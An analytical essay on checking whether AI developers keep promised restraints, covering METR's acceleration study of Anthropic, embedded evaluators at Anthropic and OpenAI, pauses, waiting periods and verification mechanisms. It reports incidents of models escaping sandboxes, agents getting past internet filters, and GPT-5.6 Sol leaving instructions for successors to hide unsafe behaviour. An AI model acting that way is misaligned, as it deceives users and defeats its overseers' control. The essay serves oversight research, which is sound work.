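METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, to measure how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. It estimated that the models' scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic had made about two years of progress at the old rate in a single year.

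Anthropic had already published a figure of 1.7 in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR said its own figure was higher because it included new models Anthropic had not yet released. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express. They had a large effect because the newer growth rate covers only about a year, and a few high scores at the end of a short period make the trend line much steeper.

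Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of Anthropic's internal models no longer fit the view that its progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Someone who saw only the public models could still argue for that view. When a company withholds its best models, outsiders therefore lack the best evidence of how fast it is progressing.

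The interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analysis choices, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that the figure may have fallen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Overall, METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before, but allowed that the true figure could be near 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

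Staff testimony was of little use for measuring how much AI sped up the company's work. In informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system, employees using the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Employees may still be good witnesses on other matters, since an engineer can badly misjudge how much an AI model speeds up her work and still know whether a training run took place last week.

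### Comparing public and private statements

METR could also read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR used numbers in the private version to calculate a value of 1.97 for one leading indicator.

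KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty, but it matters when a company has tied a warning to a threshold, because a reader will take a figure below 2 as a sign that nothing has happened yet. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

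METR (2026) had already disagreed with Anthropic publicly in May, when it found that the same section of an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, wording and broad question categories. Anthropic still gave METR greater access in August, which is encouraging given the concern that companies will only invite evaluators who agree with them.

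### What Anthropic removed

Under the terms of the assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence, including, according to Mowshowitz, the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered. METR concluded that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

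ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in reply from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that an exact account of what was driving the speedup would be commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that METR worries about.

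His second reason is better than an ordinary trade-secret defence. If a research method doubles the speed of progress, publishing it would work against any attempt to slow the industry down. But this reason could justify removing almost any evidence of why a developer is moving quickly, and readers can't tell whether a removed detail was dangerous or embarrassing. Anthropic could reduce the problem by letting a second, unconnected evaluator read the unredacted evidence and publish whether it reaches the same conclusion. This would keep the methods secret without making the public rely on METR alone.

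McCandlish also said that this work is separate from the embedded evaluator scheme Anthropic has promised as part of its commitment to pacing, and began well before it. On 15 October, while the assessment was still running, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal tools under that scheme. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes their access as broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can redact only areas such as customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture. This is much narrower than a right to redact any non-public information, though how much narrower depends largely on which details Anthropic counts as architecture.

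### OpenAI's first embedded assessments

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's commitment to give evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for a first phase of assessments.

Apollo, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, will place six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims:

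1. Training did not give the models an incentive for subversion, meaning working covertly against their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

A recent reason to check is that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol had begun during training to leave instructions advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

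METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far for misbehaviour that the company's own tests may have missed. It can sample checkpoints, read records of the model's attempts during training, and set its own priorities within that run. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in outline on another assessment of the systems that monitor models. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will help monitor and debug training. This work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will publish some of what it learns.

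Apollo's terms give it less access than an employee has. They cover only agreed claims, specific models and set periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property, but it has agreed not to conceal data merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may talk only to employees OpenAI selects, though it can suggest candidates.

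| | METR's assessment of acceleration at Anthropic | METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Apollo's pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Staff and time** | About 2.5 full-time equivalents for 11 weeks | Six people, announced 15 October 2026 | Six people for four months |
| **Access** | Internal data on training, compute and unreleased models; about 15 interviews | Tools and systems broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Agreed claims, models and periods; employees selected by OpenAI |
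| **What the company may remove** | Any non-public information | Areas such as customer data, privileged information and certain architecture details | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions |

Apollo plans to publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. The rule is stricter for anything Apollo learns by talking to staff, which it can publish only if it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally attests that the information is true. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose that and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

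Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team used a withheld model to design experiments for its successor. If Apollo can find the jobs in the logs, it can publish what it found. If those logs are outside the agreed scope, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the story in writing. OpenAI would have some reason to refuse even if it had done nothing wrong, because the engineer might be mistaken or know only part of what happened. But requiring written confirmation also gives the company control over the testimony it would least like to see in print. An engineer who knows her employer will review her statement may decide not to make it.

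### Whether the pilot meets the pledge

Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot because OpenAI ran it voluntarily and the assessors are credible, but he argued that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment to employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the voluntary White House Accord that AI companies had signed in September and didn't mention Altman's earlier and stronger pledge. Mowshowitz took the omission as a sign that the company was retreating from that pledge, though he hoped the pilot would be a step towards it. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader access rights and disclosure.

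The critics are right about the access. An employee on OpenAI's risk team can ask about things other than claims agreed in advance, and can question colleagues who aren't on an approved list. OpenAI says it has security and intellectual property to protect. That explains why it would withhold particular files, but it is a weaker reason for the company to choose whom the evaluators can talk to.

The limits on scope are a more serious problem for checking a restraint than the redactions. METR can study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run thoroughly and still learn nothing about a different run that OpenAI has left out of the agreement. Neither METR's assignment nor any of Apollo's four claims covers whether OpenAI is holding back what it says it is. Apollo's claim about internal use comes closest, because it concerns what models do when OpenAI's staff use them. Apollo could use the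 same kind of records to check whether anyone was using GPT-6.1 Astra for capabilities research, but only if OpenAI agreed.

### Conditions for an independent evaluator

On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They ask for candid one-on-one conversations with staff and for access equivalent to that of a company's highly privileged employees, with exceptions for data belonging to customers and other third parties. Anthropic's terms for the embedded METR team come close to this level of access, but OpenAI's terms for Apollo clearly don't. Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the letter in a personal capacity two months before OpenAI announced the pilot that includes Transluce.

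Anthropic does worse on independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. The letter's signatories argue that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, but Accenture does. Even if its evaluators are honest, a harsh report could cost Accenture far more than the evaluation fee.

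METR relies on donations and accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates, although Anthropic gave it free model access for the assessment. That is a much weaker tie than Accenture's. Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. Mowshowitz thought its assignment looked much like contract work for OpenAI, but he also cites a report that Goodfire turned down a possible acquisition by OpenAI for more than $5 billion because it thought it could be more valuable on its own.

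The signatories would allow redactions to protect critical interests in intellectual property, security and public safety, but only for a limited time. Under this standard, Anthropic may have had good grounds for some of its redactions to METR's report. The time limit would let readers check METR's reasoning later, when a training method that gives Anthropic an advantage in November 2026 may already be widely known. Anthropic complied fairly well with Apollo's rule against removing unfavourable findings, since it let METR publish the conclusion that the August report had understated the acceleration.

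The letter also calls for several evaluation organisations in each company and for openness about their disagreements. OpenAI's choice of four assessors fits this condition best, although their assignments differ and they may not check one another's conclusions. The signatories also want protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report. None of this gives an evaluator a right to return, so a company that dislikes a report can decline to renew the agreement. NPR found that, without uniform rules, the balance of power favours AI companies over evaluators.

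### Supervisors inside banks

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, has long embedded examiners in the largest ones. Federal law lets these examiners investigate all of a bank's affairs and question officers under oath. The bank can't choose its supervisor or end the examination because it dislikes the findings, and obstructing an examiner is a crime. Evaluators embedded in AI companies have no comparable powers, so a company's refusal to show them something usually has no consequence beyond a sentence in their report.

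Bank examiners have less freedom than METR to inform the public. Their reports are generally confidential, partly because news of a weakness could start a run on the bank. The public relies on the supervisor to act on the findings, which it can do by ordering the bank to change its behaviour. METR has no such power over Anthropic, so its findings can have an effect mainly through publication. A redaction therefore weakens an AI evaluation much more than it would a bank examination.

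Even examiners with legal access may not see everything. In 2012 the Comptroller's office had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase when traders in one part of the bank lost at least $6.2 billion on complex bets. A US Senate subcommittee reported the next year that the bank had left data on the portfolio out of its routine reports to the examiners, and it criticised the examiners for failing to follow up on warning signs. An AI company could also leave data on a training run out of its reports, and an embedded team of six people would have fewer chances to notice.

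### Employees as a second source

A LessWrong reader argued that someone inside Anthropic would expose a fake pause. That argument depends on employees being able to speak out without ruining themselves, and the law gives them only partial protection. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

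This protection has gaps that matter for verifying restraint. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who schedules training jobs may fall outside it. It covers reports to state or federal authorities and to people inside the company with the power to act, but not reports to a nonprofit evaluator or a journalist. Most importantly, breaking a voluntary pause isn't in itself illegal or a catastrophic danger, so reporting it may not be protected. California's general whistleblower law covers more employees, but only if they reasonably believe they are reporting a breach of the law.

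Securities law can protect some employees who report that a developer is not holding back as it claims. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders to a federal agency, to Congress or to a supervisor. Anthropic described its training delay to investors in a formal filing, so the law could protect an employee who knew that the description was false and reported it. The European Union's AI Act extends EU whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act, but a company can abandon a voluntary restraint without breaching the Act.

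Private contracts also discourage people from speaking. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company or risk losing their vested shares. OpenAI dropped the requirement and released former staff from it. Even without such an agreement, an employee who owns shares has a strong reason to keep quiet about anything that might lower their price.

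Employees need less courage to speak in a confidential interview than to go to a regulator. The evaluator chooses names from the full staff list, meets each person without a manager present, and speaks to enough people that the company can't work out who revealed what. Anyone with something to report can then do so in a routine interview, as dozens of colleagues have had one too. OpenAI's terms for Apollo make this difficult because OpenAI selects the employees and would learn what one of them had said when Apollo asked for an attestation.

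Interviewing employees at random would find very little. If ten people in a company of 5,000 know about a violation, fifteen random interviews have about a 3% chance of including one of them. An evaluator should start with the people whose jobs would bring them into contact with a violation, such as those who assign chips to projects, manage access to the weights, or pay for rented data-centre capacity. They could notice that a secret project is using a lot of chips without knowing its purpose.

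### What a small project could keep secret

Employees are more likely to expose a violation when it involves more of them. Suppose each person who knows about it has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. If 100 people know, the chance that nobody reports it is about 13%. If only ten know, the chance rises to about 82%. In practice, a small project is even less likely to be exposed, because the company can pick people who are loyal or who agree with what it is doing.

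Ten people would find it hard to keep a new pretraining run secret. It takes a large cluster for weeks or months, and other teams that wanted those chips would ask where they had gone. Using an existing model is far easier to hide. A handful of researchers with access to the weights could ask a withheld model to design experiments or write training code, then present the results to colleagues as their own work. Those colleagues might then help build a successor without knowing that the company had broken its promise to withhold the model.

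Better AI models will probably reduce the number of people such projects need. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI was speeding up their work mainly by assisting them, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. If AI agents take over work that once needed a team, fewer people will know about it, so an embedded evaluator will have fewer people to interview. But agents can leave detailed transcripts, which the evaluator can read if the company provides them. According to Tom's Guide, METR's proposed method for investigating incidents includes both examining transcripts and interviewing employees.

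### Which facts a witness can establish

Inside witnesses can give their strongest evidence on whether a withheld capability exists. METR saw test scores for three models that Anthropic had not released, and an evaluator with similar access at OpenAI could confirm what GPT-6.1 Astra can do. Such an evaluator could also confirm that a company was ready to start a training run it says it delayed.

A witness can also give good evidence about how the company uses a model, if the usage logs are complete and the evaluator can compare them with what staff say. Access to the work itself helps most here. Anthropic decides which projects count as safety research during its waiting period, but an evaluator who can read the code and the experiments could judge whether a project labeled as safety research was really improving the next model.

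Inside access provides much weaker evidence that no hidden copy or site exists. Evaluators see the systems that the company shows them, and employees know mainly about their own projects. A tip from someone who pays the cloud bills might reveal an undeclared site, but the absence of a tip proves little. If a copy has been stolen, everyone inside the company may be unaware of it.

An embedded evaluator can watch whether a company maintains a restraint until its release condition is met, and can check the evidence for the decision to release, if the agreement runs that long. Apollo's agreement ends after four months.

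## Checking pauses, delays and waiting periods

A pause should be easier to check than a promise to withhold a model indefinitely, because it has a beginning and an end. But an outsider first has to know which activity stopped. The summary attached to Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described a delay to a model's release, but Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining, which doesn't necessarily delay the release.

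### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI held back work three times in August and September 2026, and Anthropic announced three kinds of restraint on 30 November.

| What stopped | What continued | Start and end | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning aimed at deployment | Preparations to launch GPT-6 Astra | Two weeks, announced 18 August | A model had escaped its sandbox |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Preparations to launch GPT-6 Astra | On hold until 28 August | A model had escaped its sandbox |
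| OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Use of those models without tools | Announced by 25 September, until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards | Its agents had got round restrictions |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next frontier model | Sales of current models | November to January, at least six weeks | Better security for weights, better alignment |
| Anthropic: general release of new frontier models, and full internal use of one | Updates to its Mythos and Fable models | Under way by 30 November, with no fixed end | Safety work had to keep up with development |
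| Anthropic: use of each new frontier model in capabilities research | Safety work with the new model, and any work with older ones | First 14 days after training | Slowing recursive self-improvement |

The August dates come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Heath described the August measures as a pause in frontier training efforts, but both dated measures concern reinforcement learning, so pretraining may have continued. OpenAI announced Astra on 1 September, four days after it resumed its largest run. Anyone who watched only its product launches would have missed the August pauses.

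In September, OpenAI described its pause ambiguously. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), quotes it as pausing "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. If "with tool-use" applies only to inference, all other training of those models stopped. If it applies to the whole list, pretraining could have continued, because a model learning to predict text doesn't use tools. The press generally assumed the first meaning, but an inspector would have to ask OpenAI which it meant before checking any logs.

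Reports differ on what prompted OpenAI to pause training of its latest models. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026), linked the pause to incidents in the summer. The cause matters for judging when the pause should end, because repairing the filter would address the chatbot incident but perhaps not the others.

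Anthropic gave only the months for its pretraining delay. A move from November to January could mean a delay of 32 to 91 days, and "at least six weeks" rules out only delays shorter than 42 days. Tech Trenches quotes Anthropic's share filing of 26 October, in which the company wrote that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining "for more than a month". Anthropic therefore told investors about the delay before November began, and did not invent it afterwards to explain a late start.

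The pause in general releases is the hardest to check. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic has kept releasing models in recent months, and Tech Trenches dates the latest Mythos and Fable updates to 9 November. The pause may have begun after that, or it may cover only more capable models. Tech Trenches describes it as a hold on some newer models until the classifiers that detect misuse improve. Customers can't tell that a model is being held back if they don't know it exists.

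All these accounts come from the companies themselves. METR finished its study of Anthropic's progress on 29 October, too early to see whether pretraining began in November.

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes that a developer pause certain work whenever a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would hear about it and pause related work, and they would resume only after reaching agreed safety thresholds. Outsiders could look up the failed test and its date, which would give them a clearer starting point for checking the pause. Amodei said that no safety or security incident caused Anthropic's delay, so outsiders have no such event to look up.

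### Which models have to wait

The 14-day wait is harder to check than a late start to training, because the model already exists and some of the company's staff are using it. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the rule in full. The rule applies to "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", which could mean Anthropic's own frontier or the whole industry's. If it means the industry's, a model slightly behind OpenAI's best would need no wait, even if it were the best research assistant Anthropic had ever had.

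Dated test scores, tied to a hash of each model's weights, could settle whether a model has to wait. They could also mislead, because the developer decides when to run the tests and how hard to try. A developer could avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. Suppose a model has to wait only if it beats its predecessor by five points on an agreed index. The developer could deploy five updates, each four points better than the last, and gain 20 points without waiting. Comparing each new model with the last one that waited would prevent this.

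### When the 14 days begin

A frontier model has no obvious last day of training. Developers follow pretraining with rounds of reinforcement learning and then smaller corrections, some of them made after customers have the model. Job logs and the dates of saved checkpoints show when each stage stopped, but someone still has to decide which stage counts as the end. A developer that chose an early stage could let the 14 days run out while it was still testing and adjusting the model, so the wait would add almost no delay.

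The rule covers only the days after training, so on a literal reading staff could use a nearly finished checkpoint for research while training continues. A stricter rule would cover every checkpoint from the run and end 14 days after the last substantial training job.

Access permissions are probably the best evidence that a company is observing a waiting period. The Tech Trenches critic, who works with coding agents every day, compares the 14-day rule to written instructions that an agent can ignore, and trusts software-enforced limits more. Anthropic could let only named safety staff run the new model and show an evaluator the list of those staff and every change to it. The list could still omit people who use the model if an approved researcher ran jobs for a colleague or a whole team shared one account.

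Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. The clusters are meant to stop theft, but they would also help an evaluator check that a model is being held back. If a new model is kept only on those clusters, the evaluator has one set of machines to examine, and any copy elsewhere is a breach.

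An evaluator brought in from outside could not do this work in time, because the AEF-1 standard's 20 business days for an independent evaluation are twice as long as the wait. The evaluator would have to be inside the company already, or check the records afterwards.

### Telling capability research from safety work

During the wait, Anthropic will not use the new model for research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". An inspector would therefore have to determine the purpose of the work as well as its effect. In a passage Häggström quotes, Amodei writes that AI companies have for years used models to speed up calculations on their chips and to write code for filtering data. He calls this work mundane, but both uses help a company build a better model, and the published wording doesn't make clear whether they must stop.

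Code history would show which changes the new model wrote and whether they ended up in the software that trains its successor. It would not show which changes the model suggested and an engineer typed in herself. Transcripts of the model's sessions could show those if the company kept all of them. Even then, a question about statistics may look the same whether it comes from a safety project or from the team designing the next training run.

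Safety work is exempt, and much of it also improves capabilities. Mathur reports that Anthropic is strengthening its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks models practise on, to improve alignment. If a task has a loophole, a model can earn its reward by cheating. Closing the loophole makes the model more honest and may also make it more capable, because it now has to learn the task. An engineer could honestly call this either safety work or capabilities research.

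Compute allocation is a rough check on such labels. A safety project that suddenly uses a large share of the training chips deserves a closer look. But the company assigns the labels, and a few sessions with a very capable model might produce a valuable idea with hardly any compute.

Tracking what each project produces would be more reliable. Exempt teams could register their plans before the wait begins, and the company could keep everything those teams make with the new model out of its successor's code and training data until the wait ends. Code history would then show an early transfer. The registered plans would still be needed because, without them, a team could spend two weeks on capabilities research and hand over the results on day 15. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei's essay suggests that an evaluator could judge where safety work ends, but it doesn't commit anyone to checking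 the 14 days or logging which jobs used the model.

### How much time a wait takes

Suppose each generation of models takes 90 days to build, and work on it can't begin until the previous generation's wait ends. A 14-day wait lengthens the cycle to 104 days and takes up about 13% of it. Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days. At 75 days, the middle of that range, the cycle lasts 165 days and the wait takes up about 45% of it. The developer would build about 4.1 generations a year with no wait, 3.5 with a 14-day wait and 2.2 with a 75-day wait.

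Häggström was scathing about the 14-day wait. He assumed that Anthropic would no longer be able to control AI after six more generations, and that no progress would happen during the waits. The rule would then delay that point by 6 × 14 = 84 days. Under the same assumptions, a 75-day wait would delay it by 450 days, but Häggström thinks a company in Anthropic's position should stop regardless of what its rivals do. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable.

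A fixed wait takes up a larger share of the development cycle as the cycle gets shorter. If AI systems could build a successor in ten days, a 14-day wait would make up 58% of the 24-day cycle. The developer could build at most 26 generations a year, however fast the systems worked. This is the best argument for the rule, and it fits Amodei's view, reported by The Straits Times, that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting on the next generation.

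At today's speeds the effect is probably smaller than 13%, because research continues with the previous model. If staff work half as fast with the old model as with the new one, they lose seven days of progress during a 14-day wait, which is about 7% of the lengthened cycle. If they work 80% as fast, they lose less than three days, or about 3%. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled over a year, which suggests that a single new model usually speeds up the work by less than a factor of two.

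The wait also slows a company less if its model generations overlap. The company may start pretraining the next model while it is still finishing the last one, and the wait doesn't delay that run. If the company would have spent ten days on safety testing anyway before giving its researchers the new model, a 14-day rule adds only four days.

### The proposed legal wait

The waiting period that Amodei wants in law is longer than Anthropic's own and has a different trigger. It would apply to a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a modest improvement that triggers Anthropic's wait might not trigger the legal one. A government agency could lengthen the legal wait substantially. Tech Trenches reports that the law would cover only companies at or near the frontier. Häggström notes that Amodei is unwilling to adopt the longer wait without guarantees that competitors will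 do the same.

The legal wording may be easier to enforce. It would bar a developer from using the new model "to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models", which sounds closer to a test of effect than Anthropic's phrase about the aim of the research. An inspector can trace an effect through code and training data without proving what an engineer intended. But a test of effect would also catch more innocent work, including some safety research, unless the law exempted it.

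A longer wait gives evaluators time to examine the model and interview staff, but it also makes cheating more tempting. If the old model is half as useful as the new one, a company that secretly broke a 14-day wait would gain seven days of progress, while one that broke a 75-day wait would gain more than five weeks. A legally required wait would therefore need stronger checks than Anthropic's experiment.

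### What a delay proves while research continues

Delaying a large training run doesn't stop the research that will go into it. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that researchers used less computing capacity than eight H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, to develop about half of the new methods in two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. A company could leave its largest cluster idle and still run many experiments of that size.

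If better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months, a run that starts six weeks late would get the equivalent of about 13% more compute from the same chips. Anthropic's January model could be better than the November one would have been, though it would still arrive later unless the company also shortened the training.

However, Scher notes that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger runs, and that some of the most important ones show their full benefit only at large scale. A company that really left its large clusters unused would therefore lose time and the chance to learn which ideas work at that scale. Anthropic's compute allocation for November and December would show whether it left its pretraining chips idle, gave them to customers or used them for other training.

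Staff records would also help. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to work such as alignment. If those people stopped doing capabilities research, the company gave up some of that research in addition to delaying pretraining. An evaluator could compare their new assignments with the code they wrote in December, because people may be reassigned on paper but keep doing the same work.

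### What would have happened otherwise

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers build AIs above a specified capability level. By that definition, Anthropic's delay counts as pacing only if its models reach some capability level later than they would have without it. Outsiders will eventually see when the models reach that level, but they don't know when the models would have reached it without the delay.

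An outsider could judge a delay by comparing it with the company's earlier plans. METR may already have part of this baseline for Anthropic, because the data it received included the company's forecasts for future models. A company could also publish the hash of its training schedule before announcing any pause and reveal the schedule later. The hash would prove that the schedule was not altered afterwards, but the dates might never have been realistic, since a company that expects credit for delays has a reason to plan early starts. Budgets, chip reservations and supplier contracts are better evidence, because an unrealistic date in those would cost the company money.

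Large projects also run late for ordinary reasons. If a company's previous runs had each started about four weeks behind schedule, a six-week delay would include only about two weeks of restraint. To work this out, an evaluator would need the planned and actual start dates of several past runs.

Capability scores are too noisy to replace these records. METR's estimated range for how much Anthropic's progress had sped up was far too wide to reveal a six-week shift. Comparing a developer with its rivals is also unreliable, because they may pause at the same time or speed up when it slows down.

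Claims about how much a delay hurt a developer's competitive position depend on the same missing baseline. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic's files could confirm the delay, but the size of the lost lead depends on what Anthropic and its rivals would have done if Mythos had been released earlier, which nobody can look up.

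### Scher's 28 ways to check research

Scher lists 28 mechanisms, in four groups, that governments could use to verify an international agreement banning frontier AI research. Anthropic's wait is much weaker than such a ban, but checking it is similar because an inspector has to find out whether people or AI systems are doing a forbidden kind of research. About 20 of the mechanisms could be used inside a single company that agreed to them. The rest need a state's powers or control over other companies.

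| Purpose | What a company could accept | What needs a state |
|---|---|---|
| Finding secret projects (8) | Whistleblower channels, interviews, orders from leaders to comply | Intelligence on known and unknown targets, search warrants, lie detection, sting operations |
| Watching declared organisations (12) | AI review of code, resident auditors, monitoring of work devices, signed statements, registered plans, review before publication, staff training, record-keeping, model tests, controlled workplaces | Monitoring of chip-design tools and chip factories |
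| Checking declared chips (5) | Review of training methods, training data, model use and experiments; running only approved models | None, though only a state could impose these on every chip owner |
| Limiting the spread of models and methods (3) | Protecting existing models, algorithms and data | Stopping everyone from building models that can automate AI research |

Scher's first choice for declared organisations is automated code review. An AI system reads all of a company's code and reports only findings relevant to the rules, such as the presence of a new training method, so human inspectors never see the code. This would suit a waiting period, because the system could examine every change to the next model's training software without exposing the company's methods. But inspectors need to be sure that the system sees all the code, that nobody can trick it, and that it won't try to sabotage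 the check.

Monitoring the withheld model's use would give more direct evidence. Many companies already run classifiers on customer requests. Scher thinks that adding AI research to the list of forbidden uses would be fairly easy, but that proving to outsiders that the classifier covers every machine would be hard. In Anthropic's case, the classifier would also have to separate capabilities research from safety research, and even people may disagree about which is which.

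Registering research plans in advance is less demanding. Scher points out that it mainly prevents accidental violations, but it also removes an excuse, because if a company has to register every project that uses the new model, an unregistered one is a violation whatever its purpose. He also suggests having at least five employees from different divisions sign a statement that no forbidden research is under way. This would take little effort, but he thinks it would be ineffective against a highly competent cheat.

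Independent tests could reveal more progress than a declared pause should allow. If Anthropic's next model were far better than the time and chips it had declared would suggest, an inspector would have reason to recheck the logs. The result wouldn't prove that Anthropic had broken the pause, since researchers are still poor at predicting a model's capabilities from what went into it.

A state can also investigate a company that refuses to cooperate. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways of finding secret projects. Governments can reward whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. States can also agree to inspect each other at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand such inspections, which the inspected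 state can't refuse, but no member has ever demanded one.

A state can also deter violations before anyone investigates. Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut frontier AI research to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. Anthropic's engineers face no comparable penalty for breaking a voluntary 14-day rule, so the company would have to rely more on access controls and logs.

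None of the checks on declared chips and code would catch research at a secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem. Today a secret project needs skilled researchers as well as chips, and he estimates that only tens of thousands of people worldwide have the relevant skills. Once models can do most AI research, a secret project will need only chips and a copy of a capable enough model, which a company that wanted to break its waiting period would already have.

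## Monitoring quotas and ceilings

An inspector who checks a waiting period has to judge what people were using a model for. A quota partly avoids this problem because the inspector can compare an amount, such as the compute in a training run or the share of a company's chips used for safety research, with a set number. But the comparison means little until the parties have agreed on five things.

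Quotas and ceilings need a unit, such as FLOP or chip-hours, and a baseline that fixes what the count includes and when it starts. They also need a meter, meaning a record or instrument that supplies the figure and that someone other than the developer can read. The reporting period matters because a company that reports only an annual average can exceed its limit in March and still appear compliant in December. They also need a rule for overruns, which is much easier to agree on before one happens. In 2023 OpenAI promised to reserve a share of its compute for safety, and in November 2026 it proposed a ceiling on how capable models may become, but neither the promise nor the proposal included all five of these elements.

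### Compute ceilings

A compute ceiling limits the total number of operations in a training run. Engineers estimate that total for a language model with a short formula:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. When the model predicts a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

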